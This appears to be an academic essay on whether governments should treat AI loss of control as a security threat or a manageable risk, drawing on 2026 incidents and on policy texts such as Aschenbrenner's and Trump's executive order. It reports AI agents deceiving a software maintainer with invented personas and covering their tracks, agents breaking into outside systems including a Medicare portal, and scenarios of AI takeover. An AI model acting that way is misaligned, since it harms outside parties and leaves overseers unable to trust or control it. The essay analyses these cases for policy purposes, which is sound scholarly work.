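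Corry wrote that risk politics has "its own advantages and dangers", and the harshness that Aradau and van Munster describe is consistent with that. It is also a reason not to recommend risk politics simply because it is calmer. Most of that harshness comes from the demand for zero risk. A council that adopts a building code doesn't demand zero risk, because it knows that a few houses will burn each year and accepts this. Officials find it much harder to settle on a tolerable level of risk when a single failure could be irreversible and nobody can estimate its probability, as is the case with loss of control of AI on the strict definition.

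## Whether a misaligned AI is a threat or a risk

At first sight, loss of control of AI looks like a natural case for riskification. The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. No enemy intends the harm.
2. The harm arises from conditions, such as the way companies train their models, their haste and the weakness of their tests.
3. People can govern those conditions.
4. Governments should therefore govern them, much as they govern aviation safety, and should not declare an emergency.

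Each premise has a good deal of truth in it, but none holds for the whole of the danger. The conclusion also depends on the unstated assumptions that there will be enough time to govern the conditions and that no mistake along the way will be irreversible.

### A danger that can deceive

Engineers protect a town from floods by measuring how high the river has risen in the past and building a levee somewhat higher. This works because the river doesn't respond to the levee. A burglar might respond to security measures by lying low while being watched or waiting for a night when nobody is on patrol. A capable misaligned AI might do the same, even though nobody sent it.

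The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, came across an example in July 2026. It had given AI agents a cybersecurity puzzle on a simulated network, with access to the real internet and without the filters that developers put on public models. AISI's *Incident Report* describes how one agent tried to get malicious code into a real open-source software project and invented people online to press the project's maintainer to accept it. When someone challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no evidence of harm in the real world. The agent was trying to solve the puzzle, and nobody had told it to deceive anyone.

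AISI could not be certain when the agent understood that its actions were real, or how far it believed it was in a fictional test. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) examined this by replaying the situation in simulation. The model, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, often reasoned that the people it was targeting were part of the simulation, and gave invalid reasons for thinking so. It also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that attacking would harm real people. Tests of other companies' models produced similar results, though the problem was particularly marked in Mythos 5.

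A person who behaved like this would be either lying or fooling themselves. The equivalent for a model is hard to identify, but it may not matter much to a regulator, because someone who monitored the agent by reading its stated reasons would have been misinformed either way.

A system that covers its tracks is more like an opponent than a flood, because it involves something like the contest of wills that Buzan found missing in pollution. But most of what governments do to enemies, such as threatening them, bargaining with their leaders and putting pressure on the countries that shelter them, makes no sense here. No hostile government stood behind Mythos 5, and there was nobody to deter.

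People who build safeguards against an opponent assume that the opponent will look for gaps, and that design habit does carry over. AISI concluded from its own incident that good containment should not depend on a model choosing to leave its boundaries alone. Banks design vaults on the same assumption without needing a state of emergency.

The first premise also doesn't show that an AI system's escape from human control is a risk rather than a threat. Even if nobody intends the escape, it could still be a threat, because a threat doesn't need an enemy. Which one it is depends on whether the harm comes from conditions or from the system itself.

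### Where the conditions end and the system begins

There is strong evidence that conditions matter. AISI traced its incident partly to its own choices. It had left internet access open, had not set up real-time monitoring of the test, and had not told the agent to leave outsiders alone. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions also led the agent to treat the puzzle as unsolvable within the rules.

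Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four other cases, in which Claude models got into real organizations' systems without permission. All four happened in tests built by the same outside partner. The instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but a set-up error left the models online. Anthropic then searched about 481 million records of its models' activity and found no other cases as serious. That result roughly fits the view that the set-up error was mainly responsible. But Claude carried out part of the search, and an earlier, smaller search had missed one of the four cases.

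However, the set-up doesn't fully explain the incident. AISI ran its puzzle 122 times with seven models. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine of its 43 runs. AISI's figures imply one such run out of 35 for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and none out of 44 for the other five models. The comparison is rough because the runs differed in other ways, but the gap is large enough to suggest that something about Mythos 5 mattered too. In some runs, an agent went out of bounds even though it had what it needed to solve the puzzle as intended. AISI (2026) later investigated the incident as a failure of both alignment and containment.

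A defender of riskification can reply that a model's tendencies are also a product of conditions, because they come from its training. That seems right, so the second premise holds. But the harm then happens in two steps. Training and testing produce a system with certain tendencies, and then the system acts. Until it acts, people can only work on the conditions. Once it is acting outside human control, it is a direct cause of harm and has to be stopped, whatever produced its tendencies.

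Both frames therefore fit the July test. In threat logic, a program was attacking strangers on the internet and had to be stopped. AISI declared a security incident, ended all the runs and isolated the machines within about an hour. In risk logic, the problem was that a test could reach strangers at all. AISI responded by restricting internet access, introducing live monitoring and adding checks that agents can solve each task by the intended route. Without these changes the next test could have gone the same way, but the agent would have carried on in the meantime if AISI had not also stopped the runs.

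A government can act fast against an AI system without securitizing AI. In its quick response, AISI took no extraordinary measures in the Copenhagen School's sense. It suspended no rules, and it published an account of its own mistakes a week later. Fire brigades also deal with direct causes of harm every day under ordinary law.

The outcome of the July test is only partly reassuring. AISI admits that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on human vigilance, with no technical barrier that would reliably stop a more capable agent.

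### Conditions in another country's laboratories

On 19 June 2026, an AI agent inside OpenAI was researching medical spending. It failed to get non-public data from one Australian health agency, so it broke into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and retrieved data, some of it non-public. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what happened next from emails and text messages that a minister tabled in parliament.

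OpenAI had recorded the breach internally by 12 August, after reviewing billions of past runs. On 10 September it emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, but the email went to an inbox for public tip-offs and nobody noticed it until the next day. The prime minister's office heard nine days after the email. In SBS News' *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals* (2026), Prime Minister Anthony Albanese is quoted as saying that no personal information was believed to have been accessed.

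The breach is easy to describe as a threat, since a foreign program had broken into a government computer. Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026) quotes an official release about "a rogue AI agent" that "had infiltrated government websites", and Australia's signals intelligence agency helped with the review that followed. But the government could do very little by treating the breach as a threat. There was no intruder to expel, because the agent had left almost twelve weeks before anyone in Canberra knew about it.

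Australia had no enemy to confront either. The agent belonged to OpenAI, a company in the United States, which is an Australian ally, and OpenAI said the breach was unintentional. The Straits Times' *Australia steps up response to AI after OpenAI bot breaches health system* (2026) reported more scrutiny of the two countries' technology relations, which falls far short of treating the United States as an adversary. If the agent had belonged to a Chinese company, many people would probably have assumed it was spying, even if its training, its permissions and the flaw in the portal had been identical.

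Risk logic gave the government more to act on. It could itself fix the conditions in Australia, where the portal had a flaw and a serious warning could wait in an inbox for a day and a half. But it had no control over the conditions inside OpenAI, which was running an agent without the usual safeguards of its public models and took weeks to notice what the agent had done.

In November the government accepted 18 recommendations, and nearly all of those reported follow risk logic. Bot Mutiny reports that they include considering compulsory, time-limited reporting of AI safety incidents, including misaligned behaviour, and options for an offence of failing to prevent harm. ABC News' *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach* (2026) adds a plan for a new regulator. The government did not publish the review's findings, which may be a trace of security thinking or just the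 usual reluctance of governments to describe weaknesses in their own systems.

A reporting rule might have shortened the twelve weeks of silence, but it would not have prevented the breach. Australia can set conditions for companies that want to sell AI there, and a company like OpenAI would have reason to take them seriously. But the agent that broke into the portal was not on sale. It was working inside the company, which American law can regulate far more than Australian law can. The third premise, that people can govern the conditions, is therefore much more convincing for the United States than for Australia.

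Climate policy faces a similar problem, because no country can cut another's emissions. But a country that cuts its own emissions at least removes its share of the harm, while one that makes its own AI laboratories perfectly safe removes only its share of the chance that something goes wrong, and could still suffer the whole harm from a system built elsewhere. Unlike a building code, riskification within one country is therefore incomplete without agreement among all the states whose laboratories could produce a dangerous system.

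### Little time and no second try

Paul Christiano helped invent the technique of training AI models on human feedback and later headed AI safety at the US government's AI Safety Institute. *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) quotes him as seeing "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years". By a takeover he means that AI systems pursuing goals control what happens on Earth, and that a US president who tried to stop them would be as ineffective as a private citizen trying to stop the US military. If development continues as fast as possible, he thinks the chance is "something like a coin flip". In an interview, *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), he put the risk over the next year closer to 10% than to 1%.

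These numbers are one expert's judgement, since nobody has a record of past takeovers to calculate from, and the UN panel declined to give a figure. Christiano had recently joined OpenAI's board, though he spoke to Patel as a private citizen. Tucker, Dignum and Ericson suspect that talk of loss of control helps to advertise what the models can do. *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (Constantin, 2026) quotes Christiano on the laboratories' work on algorithms: "I think they should stop that right now." Advertising seems a poor explanation in this case, because a company seldom promotes itself by having a board member call for its research to stop.

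If Christiano is even roughly right, regulators have much less time than they usually do in risk politics. Building codes improve over decades, and aviation authorities study each crash to make the next generation of aircraft safer. Australia plans to introduce AI safety legislation in 2027, and about a third of Christiano's three years could pass before it takes effect. Regulators also can't count on learning from a failure if control is gone for good, so they would have to learn everything from near misses such as the July test.

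*Existential security* (Hobson and Corry, 2023) describes threats as looming, and a 50% chance of losing control within three years certainly fits that description. But the system that would take over doesn't exist yet, so it can't be a direct cause of anything. Christiano's language fits both frames. "Takeover" suggests an invader, but he also told his audience that the most likely cause of death for most of them was "an AI accident".

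His proposal is just as hard to classify. Patel reports that he wants laboratories to pause progress on algorithms until they can protect their models and research secrets from theft. A pause would act on the conditions that make a takeover possible, which fits the logic of risk. But if a government ordered several of the world's most prominent companies to stop their main research at once, most people would call it an emergency measure. Measures against an urgent risk can be as drastic as those against a threat, even though the urgency doesn't make it a threat.

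Hobson and Corry warn about this combination, and their warning carries some weight because Corry set out the theory of riskification. An emergency declared over a threat is at least limited to whoever poses it, but the conditions that make a catastrophe possible may be almost anywhere, so a government that uses emergency powers against them has no obvious place to stop. Their example is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's "vulnerable world hypothesis", the idea that some future invention might let a few people destroy civilization. They think its reasoning leads to surveillance of the whole planet.

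The warning applies to AI more strongly the more people a government would have to watch. As long as only a few companies can train the most capable models, inspectors can visit those companies and leave everyone else alone. If the methods leak or become cheap, the same policy could require watching a great many people who own computers. This is a reason to act while the number is small and to write limits into whatever powers governments take.

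Christiano also doubts that people could control such a system if they built it. In Patel's summary, he thinks no single current approach has better than even odds of letting people control superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans. A regulator can't order a company to use a method that nobody has discovered, but it can still refuse permission to train a system until somebody shows that the system would be safe. The third premise therefore holds without a technical solution only if governing the conditions includes the power to refuse that permission.

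### Sudden and gradual catastrophe

Whether threat logic or risk logic fits may also depend on what kind of catastrophe people expect. The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh distinguishes decisive catastrophes from accumulative ones. A decisive catastrophe is an abrupt, large-scale event that wipes out humanity or permanently ruins its prospects. In an accumulative catastrophe, smaller harms build up and weaken society over a long time, until a shock causes a collapse from which it can't recover.

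*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) illustrates the decisive kind of risk with Bostrom's thought experiment about a superintelligent system given the goal of making as many paper clips as possible. The system infers that people might switch it off, which would mean fewer paper clips, and that human bodies contain useful atoms. It has access to factories, supply chains and power grids everywhere. Each resource it takes makes it better at taking the next, and people have no way to resist.

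The accumulative example is set in 2035, and no single system is in charge. Fake videos make it nearly impossible to know what is true. Criminals hack household devices, governments watch everyone, and trading algorithms make markets unstable. These problems make one another worse, since people who trust nothing are harder to govern and easier to frighten. Then an AI-driven cyberattack blacks out power grids on three continents. Markets crash, riots break out, and governments are too busy with their own crises to help one another. Regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

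Kasirzadeh's advice on governance partly supports matching threat logic with decisive risks and risk logic with accumulative ones. For decisive risks, Kasirzadeh recommends centralized and stringent control, including rapid-response protocols and an authority that could mobilize resources in a crisis. A network of local and regional bodies, similar to environmental protection agencies, would handle accumulative risks.

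The match is not very good, however. A catastrophe is decisive because the harm arrives quickly, but the speed of the harm doesn't determine when people can prevent it. They have to act before the paper-clip system starts taking over factories, when somebody chooses its goal, decides to train it or connects it to the power grid. Most of Kasirzadeh's proposals for decisive risks apply to those moments. They include an agreement modelled on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, close monitoring of research and a limit on how many systems a superintelligence can reach. All of these govern the conditions that make a catastrophe possible. Engineers inspect a dam for decades because it could burst in minutes, and work on these conditions likewise matters more when a catastrophe would be fast.

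Threat logic also applies to parts of the accumulative story, since its hackers and terrorists cause harm directly and a blackout across three continents would be an emergency. The story is invented, and because much of it is about misuse, it is only a partial guide to loss of control. Kasirzadeh responds to the objection that nobody could track so many small harms by arguing that the model's complexity is an advantage, because it makes people look at how harms interact. That is a reasonable answer for a researcher, but a regulator still needs to know when society is getting close to collapse, and Kasirzadeh leaves that question to other work.

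People could still lose control of AI gradually. Companies and governments might give AI agents a little more access each year to save money, with no single step looking like an emergency. People using threat logic would probably miss this. Albanese could not have persuaded Australians that a breach of a statistics portal endangered the nation's survival, and the claim would have been false. People using risk logic can take a small breach seriously as a sign of what agents do with too much access and too little supervision.

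Which logic fits therefore depends more on whether people still control the system when they have to act than on how fast the catastrophe happens.

### Before training, in deployment and after control is lost

Before anyone trains a dangerous system, risk logic clearly fits better. No such system exists yet to defend against, but the governments that host the laboratories can act on the conditions that might produce one. The possibility of irreversible harm is a reason for a very wide safety margin, which may mean that nobody gets permission to build certain systems. Such a ban would be severe, but a legislature could debate it openly and pass it as ordinary law.

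Threat logic is also most likely to mislead at this stage, before the AI exists. It requires a direct cause of harm, and the only candidates are people. A government that insists on finding a threat will settle on the company that plans to build the system, or the rival state that might build it first. Christiano's concern about theft shows how reasonable it can sound to focus on the rival state. As Patel summarizes his argument, if China could steal a powerful model, American laboratories could no longer slow down, even if they saw their own models going wrong. Security against theft may well be necessary for a pause, but it doesn't make the American models behave any better.

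Risk logic still fits best once a system is in use, provided that the people in charge expect it to look for gaps in its safeguards, which a flood does not do, and perhaps to behave differently when it notices a test. Use inside the company has to count too, because OpenAI's agent did its damage without ever becoming a public product. Somebody must also be able to stop a system within minutes under rules agreed beforehand, as AISI more or less did. These measures use techniques from security work without requiring secrecy towards the public or a claim that the nation's survival is at stake.

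Threat logic fits after people lose control of an AI, because the system is then a direct cause of harm and standards for training it are of no immediate use. A government might need to shut down data centres, disconnect networks or take over private equipment, and it might not have time to ask parliament. If survival were at stake, it would be strange to object to these measures because they were extraordinary.

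Threat logic may fit best after people have lost control of an AI, when emergency action can achieve least. On the strict definition, people have lost control only when getting it back is extremely costly or impossible. The EU's looser definition includes temporary loss, which leaves more room for emergency action, because a few hours in which a shutdown could still work would be very valuable. Governments could use those hours only if they had already decided, as part of managing the risk, who may order a shutdown, how long the order lasts and who can overrule it.

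Even then, the threat would be the AI system and not the country it came from. The engineers who built it and the government with authority over the machines it runs on would probably be best able to stop it, and both might be abroad. Australia found out about the Medicare breach because OpenAI sent an email. A government that treated an escaped system's country of origin as the attacker could lose the help of the people who know most about the system.

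## Protecting the nation or protecting humanity

Two politicians can both call advanced AI a threat to survival and support opposite policies. One might want an emergency programme to build it before China does, while the other wants an emergency ban on building it. Both are securitizing AI. Anyone choosing between securitization and riskification therefore also has to decide what needs protection, where the danger comes from and how to respond.

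### Four texts from 2023 and 2024

In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, who had worked at OpenAI on controlling very capable AI, published the book-length essay *Situational Awareness*. He expected artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that does knowledge work at least as well as people, as early as 2027. Lawfare noted that he was also raising millions of dollars for an investment fund based on this thesis. In the chapter *The Free World Must Prevail*, he wrote that "superintelligence is a matter of national security, and the United States must win". In *Parting Thoughts*, he called superintelligence a weapon more powerful than any before it and argued that liberty would not survive if Xi Jinping, China's leader, got AGI first.

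President Joe Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI also aimed to protect the United States, but mostly by changing how companies develop AI. Companies training the most capable models had to report their plans to the government and share the results of safety tests. The order covered models that might evade human control through deception as well as models that might help someone build a weapon. Trump revoked it in January 2025.

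In May 2023, the Center for AI Safety, an American research organization, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories included Bengio and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

In March 2024, Chinese and Western scientists met in Beijing as part of the International Dialogues on AI Safety and issued a statement proposing red lines that no AI system should cross. For example, a system should not copy or improve itself without human approval, seek power, or mislead its makers about what it can do. The scientists wanted governments to register large training runs and developers to show that their systems would not cross these lines.

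| | Threat logic | Risk logic |
|---|---|---|
| Protect the nation | Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness*: reach superintelligence before China does | Biden's executive order: make developers test their models and report to the government |
| Protect humanity | Center for AI Safety statement: give extinction from AI the same kind of priority as nuclear war | Beijing statement: set red lines and register large training runs |

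Some of the texts fit their cells only roughly. The Center for AI Safety used the word "risk" in its sentence and asked for no extraordinary measures, so the sentence is at most half of a securitizing move. It belongs under threat logic because the Center presented human survival as at stake and claimed priority for the issue on that basis. Biden's order relied partly on the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law, to make companies report. Still, the rows do differ, and Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells found a similar tension between nation and humanity in the 25 texts they coded.

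The grid leaves out where the danger comes from. For Aschenbrenner it comes mainly from China, while in the other three texts it comes mainly from AI and how people build and use it. A government could also declare an emergency to protect its citizens from a system its own companies built. None of the four texts proposes this, although a country with leading AI laboratories would need it if one of them lost control of a model.

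### Macrosecuritization and the record of great powers

In a 2009 article, Buzan and Wæver used the term "macrosecuritization" for securitization above the level of the state. During the Cold War, leaders on each side claimed to be defending something larger than their own countries, such as the West or socialism. These larger conflicts determined the priority of smaller ones and restrained them. Greece and Turkey, for example, remained formal allies in NATO through decades of hostility.

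An appeal to protect humanity from AI might lead the United States and China to treat their rivalry as less important than keeping AI under control, though they would still compete. This requires a danger that they share. The Cold War is a discouraging precedent in that respect, because each bloc united against the other.

Nathan Sears, a Canadian political scientist, asked why states so rarely unite against dangers to everyone. In the doctoral thesis he finished shortly before his death in 2023, he considered ten attempts to persuade the world that something endangered all of humanity. Four had at least some success: those about the spread of nuclear weapons, biological weapons, the hole in the ozone layer, and nuclear winter (the cold and darkness that might follow a nuclear war). The six less successful attempts were about international control of atomic energy in the 1940s, a ban on nuclear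 weapons, global warming, the more recent "climate emergency", the loss of biodiversity, and AI.

Sears argues that because no world government can speak for humanity, the great powers decide whether an appeal to protect humanity succeeds. They choose between two competing narratives, one about the survival of humanity and the other about the survival of the nation. When they favor the national narrative, Sears writes, "fear of 'the Other' outweighs fear of an existential threat". Their choice depends on how stable the balance of power is, which domestic groups influence the government, and what leaders believe about the danger.

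The failure to control atomic energy is his clearest case. After the bombing of Hiroshima, leading scientists and many politicians called for international control, and the United States proposed it in 1946 in the Baruch Plan. But both governments feared losing an arms race more than having one. The Soviet Union would not give up building a bomb while the Americans still had one, and the Americans wanted controls in place before they gave theirs up.

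Ten cases are not many, and they overlap, since four concern nuclear weapons and two concern the climate. Which ones succeeded is also debatable. In *Nathan Sears* (2023), a tribute to his colleague, Haydn Belfield doubts that the Biological Weapons Convention should count as a success, because the Soviet Union cheated and launched the largest biological weapons programme ever. He also suggests a success that Sears left out, the agreement between the superpowers to limit anti-ballistic missiles. Accepting both corrections would replace one success with another and leave the total at four. It is too early to call AI a failure, because governments are still deciding what to do about it.

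It is even harder to tell whether the national story causes the failures. Rivalry between great powers could both make leaders talk about national survival and prevent them from cooperating, in which case changing how they talk would achieve little. The political scientist Florian Rabitz offers an explanation that doesn't depend on framing. When a technology is new, states don't know what it will do and have very unequal capacities to develop it, which makes a strong agreement difficult. This difficulty eases over time, but by the time it does, societies depend on the technology.

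The successes suggest that great powers are much more likely to protect humanity when they don't have to give up much that they value. The Non-Proliferation Treaty let five states keep their nuclear weapons. Before signing the convention against biological weapons, the United States had renounced them, partly because they seemed to have little military use. Manufacturers found substitutes for the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer.

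Sears's cases suggest that appeals to humanity seldom prevail when great powers think heeding them would harm their own security. Such appeals are even less likely to succeed with AI, since giving up a lead in it would be a far greater sacrifice than giving up germ weapons. But a government's view of its security could change if it came to believe that its own laboratories were about to build something nobody could control.

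### Whether a lead would buy safety

In *Against Aschenbrenner* (2024), Futerman applied Sears's argument to Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness*. He counted 31 uses of "national security" in the text and 6 of "humanity". Of 7 uses of "existential", only 1 clearly refers to the danger that AGI poses to humanity, while 3 refer to an "existential race" with China. Aschenbrenner writes that the scenario that worries him most is China or another adversary stealing a crucial model. Futerman concludes that Aschenbrenner presents China as the threat, whereas people who want to protect humanity usually present superintelligence itself as the threat.

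Word counts are crude evidence, because a writer can discuss loss of control at length without using either "humanity" or "existential". Aschenbrenner devotes a chapter to the subject. In its summary, reproduced in Bmann Consulting's notes on *Situational Awareness*, he calls controlling AI much smarter than people an unsolved technical problem and warns that failure could easily be catastrophic. He also uses this risk to argue for winning the AI race. He thinks a healthy lead would give the United States and its allies a margin for error, because a country two years ahead of its rival could stop for six months to fix a dangerous model without losing its lead. A two-week lead would be too short for that.

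The two writers therefore disagree mainly about whether a government would use its lead to work on safety. Futerman thinks it probably wouldn't. To build the lead, the government would have to persuade itself and the public that survival depends on staying ahead, and to slow down, it would then have to persuade them of nearly the opposite. He points out that the United States continued the Manhattan Project after Nazi Germany's attempt to build a bomb had failed. Americans later worried about a "missile gap" in the Soviet Union's favour that did not exist. These cases show how easily a country can keep racing when no rival is close behind. They are less conclusive about AI, because an atomic bomb could not escape its owners' control, and the fear that an AI could might make a government more willing to pause.

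Aschenbrenner briefly dismisses a pause, and Futerman reasonably objects that a plan this dangerous needs a better argument against the obvious alternative. Futerman's own argument that a pause would not require much now looks weaker. He reasoned that AGI might cost so much that only a vast government project could build it, so without national securitization it would arrive much later. But private companies built the models behind the 2026 break-ins without such a project.

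Futerman also objects that building superintelligence could provoke a nuclear war. Aschenbrenner expects superintelligence to give its owner an advantage that holds even against nuclear deterrents. If a nuclear-armed rival believed this, it would have a reason to attack before the system was finished. Futerman thinks the same fear could lead governments to agree that none of them should build it. They would have an advantage over the negotiators of 1946, because nobody yet has a superintelligence to give up. But the country with the best existing models might be as reluctant to surrender its lead as the United States was to surrender the bomb.

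Futerman argues that national securitization leads governments to speed up AI development, except when they see the AGI itself as the threat. He expects people who see it that way to want to protect all of humanity, but a president who cared only about Americans would also want to stop an American laboratory from building something that might kill them. Someone who cares about the whole world may still want to race if they think the danger is China. Aschenbrenner comes close to this position, since he writes of a duty to "the free world" and to all of humanity. For loss of control, then, a government's view of where the danger comes from probably matters more than whom it wants to protect.

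This president would still face the problem that stopping American laboratories does not stop Chinese ones. An agreement is the obvious solution, but it could be unstable. Each side might suspect the other of training a forbidden model in secret, and the side that cheated first could gain a great deal. Futerman accepts that this is the strongest argument against his hope that governments will unite to stop the development of AGI.

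He replies that people who make this argument often conclude too quickly that national securitization is best. Governments could instead manage AI as a risk, leave it to normal politics, or treat it as a threat to humanity without signing an agreement. For example, companies can protect their models from theft and governments can require safety tests without anyone declaring that the nation's survival is at stake.

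Futerman is right that the weakness of one policy doesn't prove the strength of another. But his alternatives don't solve the problem that made an agreement attractive, because an American licensing law wouldn't apply to Chinese laboratories, much as Australian law doesn't apply to OpenAI's internal research. The case for the alternatives is that they do less damage if they fail. A legislature can amend a licensing law that turns out to be too strict, and such a law doesn't give a rival government a reason to start a race.

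### How the bomb became permanent

Governments may see too late, if at all, that a technology endangers everyone. *Macrosecuritisation failure and technological lock-in* (2026), an article in the *European Journal of International Relations*, builds on Sears's work to explain why states built nuclear weapons and still have them. Its author is probably Matthew Rendall, who teaches international relations at the University of Nottingham.

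When the atomic bomb was new, people disagreed about whether it threatened humanity. President Harry Truman was only half persuaded by the case for international control, and Joseph Stalin, the Soviet leader, seems never to have considered it. By the time most people recognized the danger, governments had organized their defence around the bomb, and it had become difficult to give up. This is an example of what scholars call the Collingridge dilemma, in which a technology is easiest to control when it is new, but people then know too little about it to agree that it needs controlling.

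Many people also believe that the bomb makes major wars less frequent through deterrence, though a war would be far worse if deterrence failed. Suppose, for illustration, that deterrence has a 1% chance of failing each year. A government that expects to be in office for four years runs a risk of about 4%, which it may find acceptable. Over a century the risk is about 63%. Each generation gets most of the benefits and leaves much of the expected harm to later generations, so each has a reason to keep relying on deterrence.

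Voters do little to correct this. Surveys from the Cold War and since suggest that many Americans and Russians think nuclear war could well kill them, yet most don't list it among their country's biggest problems. The danger seems distant to them, and they feel they can do nothing about it.

The same thing could happen with AI. The researchers Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares compare AI companies to people climbing a ladder in the dark. Each rung brings five times as much money, but the top rung explodes and kills everyone, and nobody knows which rung is the top. Climbing one more rung will usually look like a reasonable gamble. Working out how to align a superintelligent system may not end the danger, though some people hope it will. Alignment may be a long and messy process, more like curing all disease than curing polio, and a solution might not last.

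This usefully adds to Sears's theory by explaining how a danger can persist after the initial fear of a rival has faded. However, nuclear powers have generally had rivals, so the history of the bomb can't show how much of its permanence was due to lock-in alone. The comparison also depends on the yearly risk being low. If Christiano is right that the risk of an AI takeover in the next year is about 10%, a president could not assume that a successor would face the danger instead, though this only helps if the president believes him.

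### Who speaks for humanity

Protecting humanity requires deciding what humanity needs, and the most powerful countries are likely to make that decision. Hobson and Corry warn that a security policy for the whole species could serve "a hegemonic set of interests posing as humanity". They note that people have used the idea of humanity to exclude those they regarded as savages, and that liberal states have justified wars and interventions as protecting human life. They also doubt that people can separate the idea of security from its national origins and from the habit of looking for enemies.

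Other scholars share parts of this worry. In *Democratising Risk*, Cremer and Kemp (2024) complain that scholars of existential risk often speak of humanity as a whole while aligning themselves with the interests of elites who contribute to the danger. *The Competing Securitisation Moves of Nuclear Deterrence and Humanity's Survival* (2025), a conference paper, finds that securing humanity would carry a securitization risk of its own. In a reflection that Belfield quotes, Sears also asked who defines "humanity" and for what ends, and admitted that his own work had obscured differences between communities.

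Aschenbrenner's plan for after the race shows how the problem could arise with AI. He argues that only American leadership offers a realistic path to a nonproliferation regime that would keep superintelligence from destroying the world. Such a regime might well make everyone safer, but it would also leave the United States with what he considers the most powerful weapon in history. The Chinese government would therefore have good reason to see it as a policy for American national security presented as protection for humanity.

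One way to judge an appeal to humanity is by whether it would restrain the people who make it. Bengio's proposal to the UN Security Council does well on this test because his rules would apply equally to American and Chinese laboratories. The Center for AI Safety's statement does less well because it committed the company heads who signed it to no specific action, and their companies kept building more capable models.

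The test can be too strict, because a rule that favours powerful states can also protect everyone else. The Non-Proliferation Treaty favours the five states that it allows to have nuclear weapons, but the rest of the world is probably safer because dozens of other countries never built any. It is harder to persuade a country to accept such a rule if it has a realistic chance of building the technology itself, as China does with advanced AI.

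## What national security framing has done to AI policy

Since 2024, American officials and their advisers have increasingly treated advanced AI as a matter of national security. Some of the resulting measures are about AI and others are about China, and it isn't always clear from the announcements which are which. One way to tell is to ask whether a measure would still make sense if there were no rival state. For example, a rule that laboratories must be able to shut down their own agents would still make sense, but a plan to build superintelligence before China does would not.

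The test shows what a measure is aimed at, not whether it is good. A treaty with China to limit dangerous AI would make no sense without a rival to sign it, but it might make everyone much safer. Politicians also sometimes name a rival as the reason for something they had good grounds to do anyway, so it is best to apply the test to the measure itself and ignore their stated reason.

### A Manhattan Project and two new names

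The clearest failure is the first recommendation in the *2024 Report to Congress* from the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress. The commission called for a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. Under the proposal, the government could sign multiyear contracts with AI, cloud and data centre companies, and a special defence rating for AI supplies would give the project national priority. All 12 commissioners voted for the report.

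The recommendation doesn't address how to keep such a system under control, although the same report covers safety elsewhere, in a chapter on unsafe consumer goods from China. The commission's legal mandate is to study how economic relations with China affect American security, so it was likely to see AI as part of the rivalry with China. Without that rivalry, a government might still pay for AGI research in the hope of economic growth, but it would have little reason to do so at wartime speed.

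In February 2025, the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. That June, the US government turned its own AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, an analysis by the British defence think tank RUSI, treats both changes as signs of securitization and describes CAISI's mandate as reoriented around national security. CAISI's new tasks included assessing adversaries' AI systems and looking for hidden backdoors in them. It also tests American models for dangerous capabilities, which would be worth doing even if the US had no adversaries.

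AISI's work seems to have changed less than its name. The British government said the institute would no longer focus on bias or freedom of speech, but AISI still studies misalignment, including in its investigation of the July 2026 incident. That work is not about a rival state. A security remit may displace work on harms that have little to do with security, but loss of control is not obviously one of those harms.

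### The order on government previews

On 2 June 2026, Trump signed the executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). It directs officials to develop classified tests of how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles signals intelligence, then decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers may voluntarily give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. The order expressly does not authorize a compulsory licence.

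Most of this passes the test. The order also aims to get better cyber defences to rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities, which need them whether or not the attacker is a foreign military. It directs prosecutors to prioritise cases against people who use AI to break into computers. The opening section promises to enhance "our global AI dominance", but few of the order's provisions depend on that goal.

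A measure can pass the test and still miss loss of control, which the order doesn't mention. The order's own tests of models would catch part of the danger, because OpenAI's agents needed hacking skills to get into Hugging Face. But they measure what a model can do, not whether it tends to use those skills against the people running it. They may also come too late. The Hugging Face and Medicare break-ins happened during OpenAI's own testing and research, so a government that first sees a model a month before release may already have missed the period when it was most dangerous.

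*Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026) reports that the White House abruptly postponed a nearly identical order in late May. *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), by the lobbying firm BGR, compares the two versions and finds that the May draft allowed the government up to 90 days of access, longer than the signed order, and that some industry officials wanted to cut this to 14. Companies dislike delay for ordinary commercial reasons, so the change doesn't prove that fear of China shortened the preview, but it does show how little time the government can request under a voluntary scheme.

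Secrecy makes the scheme hard to judge. RUSI contrasts it with the EU's approach, in which the AI Office can also demand access to models, but under a published law. The American threshold is classified, so critics can't tell whether a developer's model fell below it or whether the threshold was sensible. Officials had 60 days to design the framework. *Locked Down*, Leicht's essay on the growing role of the security state in AI, reports that the administration declined to publish it that summer.

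### Eighteen days of export controls

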